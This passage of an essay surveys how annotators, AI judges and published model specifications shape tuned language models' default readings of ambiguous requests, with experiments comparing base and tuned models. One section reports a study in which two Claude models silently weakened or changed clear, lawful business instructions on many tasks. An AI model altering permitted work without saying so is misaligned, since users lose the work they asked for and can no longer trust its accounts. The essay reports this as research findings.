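This does no harm if the model can only pick one sport. If annotators notice the spelling "colour" and all switch to soccer, a model trained on their choices will answer about the right sport for 87 of the 100 askers, the most possible when choosing one sport. The missing percentages matter when the model can also cover both sports. With the values used earlier (10 for an answer about the right sport, 9 for the combined answer and 0 for the wrong sport), the American answer is better than the combined one only if more than 90% of askers mean American football. The model should therefore give the combined answer if the share is 70% and the American answer if it is 95%, but the labels are identical in both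 cases.

Real annotators will sometimes disagree about which reading is more likely. Their labels will then split according to what they believe about users, which will match the split among users only by chance. Most comparisons in the InstructGPT data had just one annotator, so the data usually couldn't show a disagreement about a particular prompt. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by asking customers to rank the answers to their own prompts, and about 30% of the rankings would then have favoured soccer.

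### The prompts that annotators skipped

Skipping very unclear prompts makes sense if the aim is clean data, but the best response to them is often a question. Suppose 50 prompts in 1,000 are so unclear that a good assistant would ask what the user meant. If annotators skip all 50, a model can learn to always answer immediately without making an error on the remaining 950.

The football question would probably not be among the 50, because it looks clear to an annotator who thinks of only one sport. The training data therefore loses the worst cases but keeps milder ambiguities, paired with confident answers.

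The prompts for the reinforcement learning step had no human labels, so very unclear ones may have remained. If so, the reward model scored responses to a kind of prompt that was rare or absent in its training comparisons. Each exchange in this step also ended after a single response, so a clarifying question never got a reply.

Some evidence suggests that labelling instructions can teach a model to express doubt. InstructGPT sometimes gave several possible answers to questions that had one fairly clear answer. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it said there was no way to predict this accurately and listed several possible outcomes, including cracking the pumpkin and obliterating it. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they had told annotators to reward humility about what one knows, but they didn't test this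 by training a second model under different instructions. If they are right, the instruction led the model to express doubt about the outcome, not about what the user meant.

### When a model does the judging

Many developers now get preferences from AI models as well as from people. In January 2025, the Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 3 405B, the tuned model in the earlier example about President Bush, along with its training data and code. To build the preference data, its developers collected responses to each prompt from several models. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average rating became the preferred one, and a lower-rated response the rejected one. The developers then trained Tülu on these pairs with DPO.

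In this pipeline, GPT-4o supplies the guess about intent. Like the contractors of 2022, it judges prompts it didn't write, and its reading of "football" comes from its own training. Tülu could therefore inherit a default from GPT-4o without anyone at the Allen Institute having considered it. GPT-4o's judgments are also likely to be more uniform than those of 40 people, because the same tendencies affect every pair. Some of Tülu's prompts were written by a model from short descriptions of imaginary people. For those prompts, there is no real user's intention to check GPT-4o's reading against.

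AI judges could also reduce the problem if developers asked them to list the plausible readings of a prompt, score every response under each one, and average the scores, weighting each reading by how common it is. The combined answer about both sports would then do well if the judge's weights were accurate. The ratings from 1 to 5 also record how much better one response is than another, but Tülu's developers discarded most of that information when they turned the ratings into pairs.

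### OpenAI's rules for unclear requests

Developers also publish rules for how their models should treat unclear requests. OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec, and the newest edition is dated October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI argues that more capable models must do more than interpret the specific instructions they receive.

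The new edition of the Model Spec, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, warns against two opposite mistakes. A model that follows instructions too literally fails in cases its users didn't anticipate, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own. For example, if a user might later regret sending an angry email, the model can say so, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

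Mowshowitz reports that when a question is ambiguous, GPT should cover all the possibilities if it can and ask for clarification as needed. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that GPT should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when an action would be expensive. One of OpenAI's examples is an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user if the recipient's bank details have changed.

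For the football question, covering the possibilities means giving the combined answer. But in the earlier example, where each annotator had only one sport in mind, the reward model ranked that answer second. A developer who adopts OpenAI's rule but trains on ordinary comparisons could therefore reward the behaviour the rule discourages.

OpenAI also limits what GPT may conclude from evidence about a user. According to Cornelißen, GPT should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and it shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. Preferences inferred from context must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher authority. The limit is stricter on matters of opinion. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's announcement, explains that users can ask GPT to take a particular perspective, but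 GPT shouldn't infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. If GPT gives everyone the same political answer, it may be following this rule, so an experimenter shouldn't automatically count that as a failure to revise a default.

Some defaults are OpenAI's choice. The October 2025 edition of its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) considers a request for code that doesn't indicate whether the user wants an explanation or only a program that runs. OpenAI preferred to write down defaults for such cases because it judged that deriving the answer from general principles each time would be impractical, and thought it would make the model less predictable. Many of these defaults are "guidelines", the weakest level of instruction, which context can override without an explicit request. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing.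 An earlier edition also made the rule about stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions a guideline, according to the list in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

A model that explains its code to everyone may be following a rule chosen for predictability, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what it has learned about what most users want. The October 2026 edition drops most of the detailed style rules and has GPT adapt to people's preferences, so the model has to infer more.

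### A policy for everyone who might send the message

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, in which it asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, a user might ask Claude to correct a misspelled name in the first line of a letter when the same misspelling appears in the third. Correcting only the first line without mentioning the third would be too literal, and rewriting the letter would be too liberal.

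Another passage starts from the fact that Claude usually can't verify who is writing. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send a given message in that context, and ask which way of responding would be best overall. This is a request for a policy, since Claude can't treat the senders of identical messages differently. If U(y,i) is the value of response y to someone who means i, the best policy gives the response with the highest value of

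Σᵢ p(i|x) · U(y,i)

where p(i|x) is the share of people sending message x who mean i. OpenAI's instruction to annotators in 2022 was to work out what the writer intended, which in practice means finding the most probable i. Anthropic's exercise is to find the best y. For the football question the most probable meaning is American football, but the best response, with the values used earlier, is the combined answer.

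Anthropic applies the exercise mainly to harmful requests. It wants Claude to refuse some tasks even if only one asker in a thousand, or in a million, would use the answer to hurt others. It considers other tasks acceptable even if most askers have bad intentions, because they could do little damage. Suppose an answer is worth 1 to each honest person, and one asker in 1,000 is malicious. If that person would cause 10,000 in harm, answering all 1,000 gives 999 − 10,000 = −9,001, so Claude should refuse. If the harm is only 10, the total is 989 and Claude should help. Since the probability that a given user is honest is 99.9% in both cases, a refusal doesn't show that a model considers the user malicious, just as a combined answer doesn't show that it considers the two sports equally likely.

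The exercise depends on a good estimate of p(i|x), which the constitution can't supply for every message. If the imagined population is mostly American, the model will choose a policy that suits Americans. Context can also change the population. In an app for Premier League fans, nearly everyone who asks about "football" means soccer.

When Anthropic published the constitution, it explained that Claude uses the document to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses. The constitution thus serves some of the same purposes as the labelling instructions given to the InstructGPT contractors, but the annotator is a model.

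### What a specification can prove

A specification is good evidence of what a developer wanted when it was published, but much weaker evidence of what the developer's models do. OpenAI states that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, and the 2026 edition repeats the warning. *SpecEval* (2025) tests models against published rules and gives an example in which GPT-4.1 makes unrealistic guarantees where the rule calls for rational optimism. OpenAI also has its own test suite, which *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes as measuring how well models follow the Spec.

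Anyone running such a test also has to find the edition of the Spec that the model was trained under, because the model may appear to break a rule that OpenAI added later. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list four updates to the Spec between September 2025 and August 2026, and the October 2026 edition is a fifth.

One recent result fits poorly with Anthropic's warning against reading instructions too liberally. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 clear, lawful business tasks, such as drafting payment terms the parties had already negotiated. He counted how often each model weakened or changed the instructions without saying so. Claude Opus 5.5 did this on 42.8% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 on 29.7%, while the other 13 models averaged 5.8%.

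The tasks were clear, so these changes were not guesses about an ambiguous request. The two Claude models altered instructions most often in legal, personnel, healthcare and financial work, where caution about possible harm could explain some of the changes. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the changes, Claude admitted to substituting its own judgment in about three quarters of cases, although a model's account of its own motives is weak evidence. The experiment also can't show what the constitution contributed, because it didn't include a version of Claude trained without one.

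Agreement between a rule and a model's behaviour is also hard to interpret. When asked how long a football game lasts, a model might cover both sports because its developer trained it to, or because many web pages on the subject already do. The rule is a more plausible cause if it requires something unusual and the behaviour appears only after tuning. The examples in a specification also affect what a model can learn from it. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. If so, they lack guidance on such cases, as does the InstructGPT data, from which annotators had removed the most unclear prompts.

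A developer could test a rule's effect directly by tuning two copies of one base model on data from the same AI judge. For the first copy, the developer would tell the judge to prefer the answer that fits the most likely reading of the prompt. For the second, the developer would tell it to prefer the answer that works best across everyone who might have sent the prompt. If only the second copy learned to cover both sports, the judge's instructions would be the cause, since both copies had the same pretraining.

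## Experiments comparing base and tuned models at inferring intent

Researchers can test what tuning adds by giving a base model and its tuned version the same incomplete requests and counting how often each correctly infers what the person meant. In the first experiments of this kind, in 2022, tuned models were much better at this. In later experiments, newer base models showed a good deal of the same ability.

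### Sentences with two features

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) introduces AmbiBench, a set of six tasks in which a person or model labels short sentences X or Y. Every sentence has two features that could determine its label. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions an animal and an outdoor location. Other sentences combine the gender of a pronoun with the presence of a religious leader, or a proper noun with a negation.

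In one experiment, each prompt contained two labelled sentences and a third to label. For example, "The hawk is in the canyon" might be labelled X and "The director is in the museum" Y. X could then mean an animal or an outdoor location. The third sentence, "The hiker is in the meadow", separates the two possibilities because it puts a human outdoors. Half of the prompts included an instruction naming the feature that determined the label, such as "contains an animal", and the other half had the words "category withheld" in its place. Each model answered 720 prompts in each condition, with the sentences, letters and correct feature chosen at random.

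When the instruction named the feature, people made no mistakes on five of the six features. Two large OpenAI models trained on what Tamkin and colleagues call human feedback data, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close. Neither size nor tuning was enough by itself, since OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter base model, davinci, did much worse, and so did smaller models trained on human feedback data.

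With the instruction withheld, nothing in the prompt identifies the right feature, so a person or model without a preference should score about 50%. People and most models did, except that people scored 100% when the feature was negation. They apparently took the word "not" to be the point of the sentence, a default reading that the models didn't share. Someone who always chooses negation will always be wrong when the intended feature is the proper noun, so an average of 50% can hide a strong preference that is visible only in the scores for individual features.

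Only 51 people took this test, with one prompt each, so eight or nine saw the version about negation. If eight people guessed at random, all of them would be right 1 time in 256, and the chance of a perfect score on at least one of six features would be about 2%. The shared preference is probably real, but the sample is too small to show whether everyone has it or only most people do.

A further experiment replaced the instruction with more examples. Participants labelled 20 sentences in a row and saw the correct answer after each. Tamkin and colleagues compared them with a *Bayesian oracle*, an ideal learner that guesses until the examples rule out one of the two features and makes no mistakes after that. The first answer shows which letter goes with which value of each feature. Each later answer has an even chance of ruling out the wrong feature. The probability that the oracle has identified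 the right feature is therefore 1/2 after two examples, 7/8 after four and 127/128 after eight.

Text-davinci-002 did better than the human participants on this test, although every model did much worse than the oracle. Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling the result superhuman, because people may have become tired or distracted over 20 sentences.

### Practice at resolving ambiguity

Tamkin and colleagues then tried to reproduce text-davinci-002's advantage by training davinci on 272 ambiguous examples from four of the six tasks. On the other two tasks, the newly trained model matched text-davinci-002 and appeared to do better over the first eight sentences. Control models trained on similar examples in which only one feature varied, so that nothing was ambiguous, didn't improve.

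The model can't have learned from these examples what users usually mean, because no feature was more common than its partner and the features in the test never appeared in the training. It could learn a procedure of considering both features until an example contradicts one. OpenAI's training data may have given text-davinci-002 the same practice by accident, because some of the InstructGPT prompts contained an instruction with a few worked examples. If some of those instructions were ambiguous, the model had to use the examples to interpret them.

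The tuning on "human feedback data" included supervised training on model outputs that people had rated highly, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF or any other preference tuning. Tamkin and colleagues add that davinci and the tuned models may have differed in size and pretraining data.

A small additional experiment was closer to a real request. The prompt contained two commands that created online storage in Japan for people with Japanese names, and text-davinci-002 had to write a command for someone with a different kind of name. It could copy the region or choose one to suit the name. For white American names it often chose another region, usually in the United States or Europe, and did so far more often than for Indian or Greek names. Adding an example that placed storage in Japan for someone whose name had the same origin as the new customer's almost eliminated this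 behavior. The model's default region therefore depended on the customer's name, but clear evidence could override it. The experiment included no base model, so the default could have come from pretraining.

### What "I have to work" means

*The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) used ordinary conversation, whereas AmbiBench has models sort artificial sentences, a task few people give an assistant. If Esther asks "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and Juan answers "I have to work", Juan means no, though he doesn't literally say it. Linguists call this kind of implied meaning an *implicature*.

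Ruis and colleagues tested models on 600 such exchanges. For most models, they compared the probability of the exchange ending in "which means no" with the probability of the same exchange ending in "which means yes". The model passed if it gave the version with the correct ending a higher probability. They averaged the results over six wordings of the prompt. Random guessing would score 50%, and people averaged 86.2%.

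| Training | Model | No examples in the prompt | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | GPT-3 175B | 57.7% | 68.7% |
| Base | Cohere 52B | 58.5% | 65.1% |
| Tuned on dialogue | BlenderBot 2.7B | 53.4% | 53.3% |
| Tuned with one instruction per dataset | Flan-T5 11B | 60.8% | 61.7% |
| Tuned with a new instruction for each example | Cohere command 52B | 60.2% | 75.4% |
| Tuned with a new instruction for each example | text-davinci-001 | 72.3% | 74.5% |
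| Tuned with a new instruction for each example | GPT-4 | 81.8% | 82.0% |

BlenderBot's training on conversations didn't help it, although it was also much smaller than most of the other models. Flan-T5 was trained on instructions, but its developers wrote only one for each dataset and reused it for thousands of examples. The models with the best scores saw a new instruction with every example, and Ruis and colleagues concluded that this kind of instruction tuning matters for understanding what people imply. GPT-4 reached 86.5%, about the human average, when the prompt also contained worked reasoning.

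The two Cohere models are the cleanest comparison, because Cohere made the command model by tuning the base model. Their accuracy differs by less than two points without examples in the prompt and by ten points with five examples. The examples seem to have taught the command model the answer format and little about implicature, since its accuracy didn't fall when Ruis and colleagues gave the examples random labels. The test without examples therefore underestimated the command model by about 15 points. But the base model improved by less than seven points with the same five examples, which suggests that tuning contributed more than familiarity with the format.

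The evidence from the OpenAI models is weaker. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how it trained the models, so something other than the tuning could explain their scores.

### Newer base models

In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) repeated the implicature test without examples on newer base models. OLMo-2, a family of open models, scored 71.7% at 7 billion parameters and 75.5% at 32 billion. Qwen3-0.6B-Base scored 63.8%, compared with 57.7% for GPT-3. The larger OLMo-2 model, with no tuning, did better than text-davinci-001 had in the original study. Ruis and colleagues had concluded that pretraining alone didn't produce this ability at the sizes they tested, but it now does to a considerable extent.

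Yu and colleagues also thought a choice between yes and no was too crude a test. They built ALTPRAG, in which a model is given two possible replies and has to explain the intention behind one and when someone might prefer it to the other. In one item, a colleague asks "Are you going to the gym?" and the possible replies are "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up" and "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both mean yes, but the second is a joke between people who know each other.

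The researchers tested 22 models from three stages of training: base, instruction-tuned (SFT), and preference-tuned with DPO. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored each explanation from 1 to 10 against a reference answer. Base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters averaged around 6, while DPO models generally scored 8 or more. GPT-4.1 also compared pairs of explanations from different stages, and the table gives the share won by the later stage.

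| Model | SFT against base | DPO against SFT | DPO against base |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 73% | 80% | 89% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 72% | 77% | 90% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 43% | 92% | 86% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 68% | 55% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 68% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 90% | 89% |

The exception is OLMo-2-32B, whose instruction-tuned version lost to its base version in 57% of pairs, although the scores out of 10 favoured the tuned version. Instruction tuning also helped the 70B Llama model less than the 8B one. It may help less when the base model is already strong, but two large models are too few to establish a pattern. DPO made a large difference to both large models.

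### A tuned model marks the exam

The way Yu and colleagues measured these gains is a problem because GPT-4o, itself a tuned model, wrote the 1,298 original items and their reference answers. Three of the paper's authors checked the items and kept the 650 that all three approved. Swapping the two replies in each item then brought the total to 1,300. The standard for a good explanation therefore came from GPT-4o, although people filtered its answers.

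The tuned models had an advantage on this test. They had been trained with DPO on the Tülu 3 preference data, which reflects GPT-4o's ratings. Yu and colleagues measured them against explanations drafted by GPT-4o, with a later OpenAI model as the judge. Some of the improvement could come from writing explanations more like those of OpenAI's models.

A judge can prefer one model's answer even when both models infer the same intent, as one published comparison shows. A nervous man on his first skydive says he is sure his parachute won't open, and the instructor replies, "Don't worry, we've double-checked it. You're in safe hands." The instruction-tuned and DPO versions of a Llama model both recognised that the instructor wanted to reassure him. GPT-4.1 preferred the DPO version's answer because it also mentioned the instructor's professionalism, which made it a fuller explanation.

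Yu and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to judge content instead of format and gave every model the same prompt, designed to make base models respond like assistants. Two trained annotators also rated 50 explanations from each stage and 50 pairs from each comparison. Their scores correlated with GPT-4.1's at 0.85 for base and SFT models and 0.65 for DPO models, and they agreed reasonably well on the pairs. So the preferences weren't peculiar to GPT-4.1, but people can also prefer the fuller of two explanations that identify the same intent.

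The implicature test avoids this problem because each item has a known answer, so the score doesn't depend on how well the model writes. Yu and colleagues reported its results only for base models. Results for the SFT and DPO versions would have shown how much of the gain on ALTPRAG came from better inference.

### Training both versions further

If tuning gives a model an understanding of intent that its base version lacks, the tuned version should keep an advantage when both receive the same further training. *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering* (Amirizaniani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides such a comparison. Its method trains models to answer personal questions, such as "Should I quit my job?", in a way that suits the person asking. The model writes down the person's likely intents before it answers. Reinforcement learning then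 rewards answers that cover the points this person would want covered and penalises answers that resemble a generic reply.

The experiment tested the method on base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. The table gives the average scores of their answers on a scale from 0 to 1, first without the method and then after training with it.

| Model | Base, ordinary | Tuned, ordinary | Base, trained | Tuned, trained |
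|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.416 | 0.383 | 0.457 | 0.450 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.536 | 0.546 | 0.575 | 0.579 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.526 | 0.519 | 0.607 | 0.595 |

In an appendix, Amirizaniani and colleagues write that the tuned versions are ahead by about 2% on average and that reinforcement learning narrows the gap. These scores only partly support that. The gap narrows for Qwen and Gemma but widens for Mistral, and the base versions of Qwen and Mistral are ahead both before and after reinforcement learning. The paper also gives a second figure for the trained Gemma base model, 0.585, which would put it ahead of the trained tuned version. The differences after training are at most 0.012, so earlier instruction tuning probably made little difference to the final result.

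Tuned models learned faster, earning higher rewards at the start of training and levelling off sooner. Some of this early advantage may have come from following the required format, with reasoning, intents and answer in separate tagged sections.

As with ALTPRAG, the judge was a tuned model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. It checked each answer against a list of points specific to the user, which should leave less room for its stylistic preferences to affect the scores. But the questions came with a description of the user's situation. For the question about quitting, the user mentions exhaustion, a growing workload and enough savings to make a change. Because the models were using evidence about a particular person, the scores don't measure what they would have assumed about someone who asked only the question.

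### The case for elicitation

According to the *elicitation* explanation, a base model can already infer what people want, and tuning makes it use that ability when it responds. This is the superficial alignment hypothesis applied to intent. The scores of newer base models support this explanation, as does the finding that 272 examples were enough for davinci to catch up on AmbiBench.

The strongest evidence comes from Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. They trained Llama-2-7B on about 1,000 good responses without the instructions that had prompted them, so the model could learn what a response looks like but not which request it answers. The model still followed instructions. An AI judge preferred its answers to those of an ordinary instruction-tuned version 43% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base model's answers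 won 2.4% of the time against the same instruction-tuned version.

Training on the wrong kind of response also worked to some extent. A model trained only to write poems from their titles won 23% of comparisons, and one trained only on mathematics word problems won 24%. When asked how US states got their names, they answered the question instead of producing a poem or a calculation. (Training on chess games didn't work, and the result was a model that produced chess moves in response to almost everything.)

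Hewitt and colleagues even got a win rate of 24% without any training, by combining the base model with three handwritten rules. The rules made the response increasingly likely to end, discouraged repeated words, and changed the probabilities of 15 words or symbols. None of the rules concerns what people want. If they make a model much more helpful, a base model's unhelpful behaviour is poor evidence that it can't tell what someone is asking for.

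One objection is that many developers now mix instruction data into pretraining, so a "base" model may already have had some tuning. Some of the base models that Yu and colleagues tested may have had such tuning. To address this objection, Hewitt and colleagues repeated their experiments on an early OLMo model whose developers hadn't deliberately included such data, and got similar results.

Two findings from 2026 extend the argument to intent. Kwon's probe for whether people wanted recognition or criticism was right 99% of the time on the base versions of two models, about the same as on the tuned versions. Kwon concludes that tuned models inherit this ability instead of gaining it from instruction tuning. *DRInQ* (2026) tested whether models understood what questions implied in context. A prompt that led the model through the literal question, the context and the speaker's intent raised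 the accuracy of gpt-5-nano, a small tuned model, from 41% to 73%, but larger models gained little or nothing. The prompt didn't change the model, so gpt-5-nano's low score had partly reflected how the researchers asked.

Elicitation probably explains much of the difference between base and tuned models, but there is reason to doubt that it explains all of it. The Cohere base model remained ten points behind its tuned version even after both received examples of the format. Hewitt and colleagues' narrower methods also fell well short of ordinary instruction tuning.

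Hewitt and colleagues tested how often Llama gave a higher probability to the correct response to an instruction than to a response to another, randomly chosen instruction. The base version did so 80% of the time and the tuned version 77%. A random response is usually about another subject, so a model can pass this test without distinguishing between the possible meanings of an ambiguous instruction. For "How long is a football game?", an answer about soccer and an answer about American football would both be much more probable than a recipe for tiramisu, whichever sport the user meant.

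Tuning could elicit abilities the base model already has and still change its defaults. For example, if all the training responses about football concerned the American game, training on those responses alone, without instructions, could make the model more likely to answer about that sport.

### Why skill is not yet a prior

Most of these tests include evidence that identifies the right answer, and strong evidence can hide large differences between priors. Suppose someone writes, "I'm going to watch Arsenal. How long is a football game?" and people asking about soccer are 1,000 times as likely to mention Arsenal as people asking about American football. A model that initially gave soccer a 30% probability should raise it to 99.8%, while one that started at 1% should raise it to 91%. Both will answer about soccer and be marked correct, but they could behave very differently if the user hadn't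 mentioned Arsenal.

The implicature test is similar, since "I have to work" leaves little doubt about Juan's answer. In AmbiBench, the researchers chose the correct feature at random, so there was no usual meaning to learn, and a preference for either feature couldn't raise the average score. Measuring a prior's accuracy would require a collection of ambiguous requests and a count of how many senders meant each thing, which none of these studies had.

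Even a test without a right answer can reveal a model's default interpretation. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 labelled examples that fitted two rules equally well. For instance, the label 1 might go with positive film reviews and 0 with negative restaurant reviews. They then asked for the label of a positive restaurant review, to see whether the model was following the sentiment or the topic.

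Davinci and text-davinci-002 both tended to follow the opinion. They differed on tasks about pairs of texts, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Davinci tended to use surface features, such as whether the two sentences shared words, whereas text-davinci-002 used meaning. Across all the tasks except reviews, davinci chose the dataset creators' intended rule 39.5% of the time, and text-davinci-002 chose it 59.1% of the time.

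This is the best evidence among these studies that tuning can change what a model assumes a person wants. The change seems sensible, since someone who labels pairs of sentences is more likely to care about their meaning than about shared words. Si and colleagues suggest that text-davinci-002 may have seen similar tasks during tuning. If so, it learned what people who build language datasets usually want, and they are a small and unusual group of users. The two models also differed in their pretraining data, so tuning may not be the cause.

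A model that knows more about users might also imitate them better. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) trained models to write the user's side of a conversation and found that those built from base models matched real users' text better than those built from instruction-tuned models. This is some evidence against the idea that tuning teaches models about users, although tuned models may instead have trouble dropping the assistant's style.

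A model can get better at using evidence about what a speaker meant while its default reading of a common word moves further from what people usually mean by it. Someone who says that "some" of the guests have arrived, for instance, usually means that not all of them have, although the sentence would be literally true if they all had. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) tested whether models adopt the usual reading more often when they reason for longer before answering. Longer reasoning instead made 30 of 40 open models read "some" or "or" more literally. It also made several of the same models better at interpreting remarks whose meaning depends on context. Qwen3-8B, for example, gained more than ten percentage points on each of two tests of this skill.

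## Experiments on whether tuned models revise their default reading

A model that always answers "How long is a football game?" for the American sport may have a prior that favours that sport, or it may only have a habit. Researchers can distinguish the two by giving the model information that favours another answer and checking how far its behaviour changes. The experiments closest to this use surveys, value questions and riddles rather than ordinary ambiguous requests.

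### Predicting one person's next answer

Sorensen and colleagues use "in-context steerability" for a model's ability to revise its probabilities based on information in the prompt. They distinguish this from using examples to bring out an ability the model already has. Two sample translations, for instance, may show a model what task to do, but they don't affect which translation of a third sentence is correct. By contrast, ten of a person's survey answers are evidence of how that person will probably answer the eleventh question.

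To measure steerability, the researchers compiled Spectrum Suite, which has more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources. Many tasks involve predicting one person's responses, such as survey answers or film ratings. Others use numbers drawn at random or sets of similar texts, such as haikus. The model reads a description and some examples, then predicts the next item. The researchers measured its accuracy and its *loss*, which is lower when the model gives the true answer a higher probability.

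The experiment compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the best of three prompt formats for each tuned model. Accuracy was significantly lower after tuning in 35 of 76 comparisons, about the same in 33 and higher in 7. (The published counts add up to 75.) On ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, the tuned versions did better in 8 of 24 comparisons and worse in 2, so tuning hadn't made the models worse at using examples in general.

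The effect is much larger when measured by loss than by accuracy. One task is to predict a person's answers to the World Values Survey from their earlier answers. The probabilities in this table are geometric means calculated from the published losses.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Probability of true answer, base | Probability of true answer, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1% | 40.4% | 22% | 1.7% |
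| Qwen3 14B | 41.1% | 40.6% | 18% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% | 39.4% | 21% | 17% |

The tuned Gemma model chose the right answer nearly as often as its base version, but it was far too confident when it was wrong. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy averaged 22 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the base model. Tuning had much less effect on Llama.

The mathematics of preference training predicts sharpening, which would produce this kind of overconfidence. But if a model revised correctly and then exaggerated the result, its top answer wouldn't change, so its accuracy wouldn't either. The 35 drops in accuracy need another explanation. Either those models started with priors too extreme for correct revision to overcome, or they made too little use of the examples. The published results average over different numbers of examples and don't separate these possibilities.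 A direct test would measure how much one more example changes the odds in the base and tuned versions. If the odds change by the same factor in both, the tuned model revises properly and only its starting point is wrong.

Two of the seven improvements were on tasks that involved predicting which chatbot response a particular person would prefer. On one of these tasks, tuning raised Gemma's accuracy from 38.0% to 44.6%, but Qwen's fell from 52.0% to 46.3%. Preference tuning trains models on this kind of choice, so it may have taught Gemma which answers chatbot users usually like, which is different from knowing what they usually mean by a question.

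### Training a model to revise

Sorensen and colleagues also developed Spectrum Tuning, a training method meant to preserve steerability. It trains a base model on sequences that each contain a description followed by several examples from one person or process, in random order. Training counts only the model's errors on the outputs and goes through the data once.

For the first output, the model usually has only the description, so it does best by giving each plausible output the right probability. By the tenth, it has nine examples and does best by adjusting those probabilities to fit them. The method therefore trains the model both to form a prior and to revise it. Ordinary instruction tuning typically pairs a request with one good response, which gives a model less training in either.

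On tasks from data sources the models hadn't trained on, Spectrum Tuning had a lower loss than the base model in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy was about the same in 10 comparisons, higher in 3 and lower in 2. The method mostly kept the base models' steerability while making them better at following a description. When asked for 100 outputs of one kind, such as names of US states, the Spectrum-tuned Gemma model produced about 40 different valid ones on average, while the ordinary tuned version produced about 6.

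A further experiment bears on whether ordinary tuning destroys steerability or only hides it. The researchers applied their method to instruction-tuned models instead of base models. Before this extra training, the instruction-tuned models' loss on multiple-choice tasks was 2.62 times that of the standard Spectrum-tuned models. Afterwards it was 1.08 times as high. Training on about 39,000 sequences, very little data compared with pretraining, had closed nearly all of the gap. Much of the ability had therefore probably survived instruction tuning, though the new training may have taught some of it again.

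However, spectrum-tuned models are poor assistants. The Gemma version scored 5.9 on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, compared with 53.8 for the ordinary tuned version.

### Training a model towards one answer

The released models in Spectrum Suite differ from their base versions in many ways. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tuned models themselves to control what changed. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two possible actions that reflect opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained separate copies of a model to favour each side and tested them repeatedly during training, sometimes asking the question neutrally and sometimes telling the model which value to follow.

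The researchers ran supervised training on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. Under supervised training, the models chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions early in the first pass through the data. With more training, they also stopped following instructions to take the other side. Both effects extended to questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of training. In the RLHF and DPO runs, models lost more steerability after the same number of steps when the KL penalty was weaker.

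The models were failing to revise their default reading, and an extreme prior doesn't explain this failure well. An explicit instruction to put the group before the individual is far stronger evidence than the spelling "colour", and even a model that starts with a 1% probability for the collectivist answer should give it when told to.

Dierking and colleagues then tested whether the models could still identify the answer they had been told to give, using the same prompt but asking which of the two actions expressed the stated value. Performance on this task fell about as fast as steerability. Training the final Llama models only on recognition questions raised both recognition and steerability from near zero to over 90%, while the models mostly kept their trained default. So a model can have a strong default and still depart from it when prompted. The recognition and steering prompts were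 worded similarly, which may account for some of the improvement.

Some of the damage was also specific to multiple choice, the format used in training. At some stages, models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words, although more training eventually weakened that ability too.

These experiments show that tuning can make models less steerable, but the conditions were unusually one-sided. In the main runs, every training question favoured the same side, so the models never saw a case where the context called for the other answer. Similarly, in the football calculations, a tuned model ignores "colour" if the annotators' comparisons don't reflect it. Developers might avoid much of the problem by including conversations in which the usual reading is wrong.

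A tuned model that revises less isn't always at fault. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) reports tests in which the prompt expressed a belief that contradicted what the model had learned. Base models generally went along with the belief at least as often as their tuned versions, except that the tuned Qwen3-8B agreed 18.1% more than its base version. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) describes tuned models as resisting brief, unsupported contradictions but accepting a coherent false passage.

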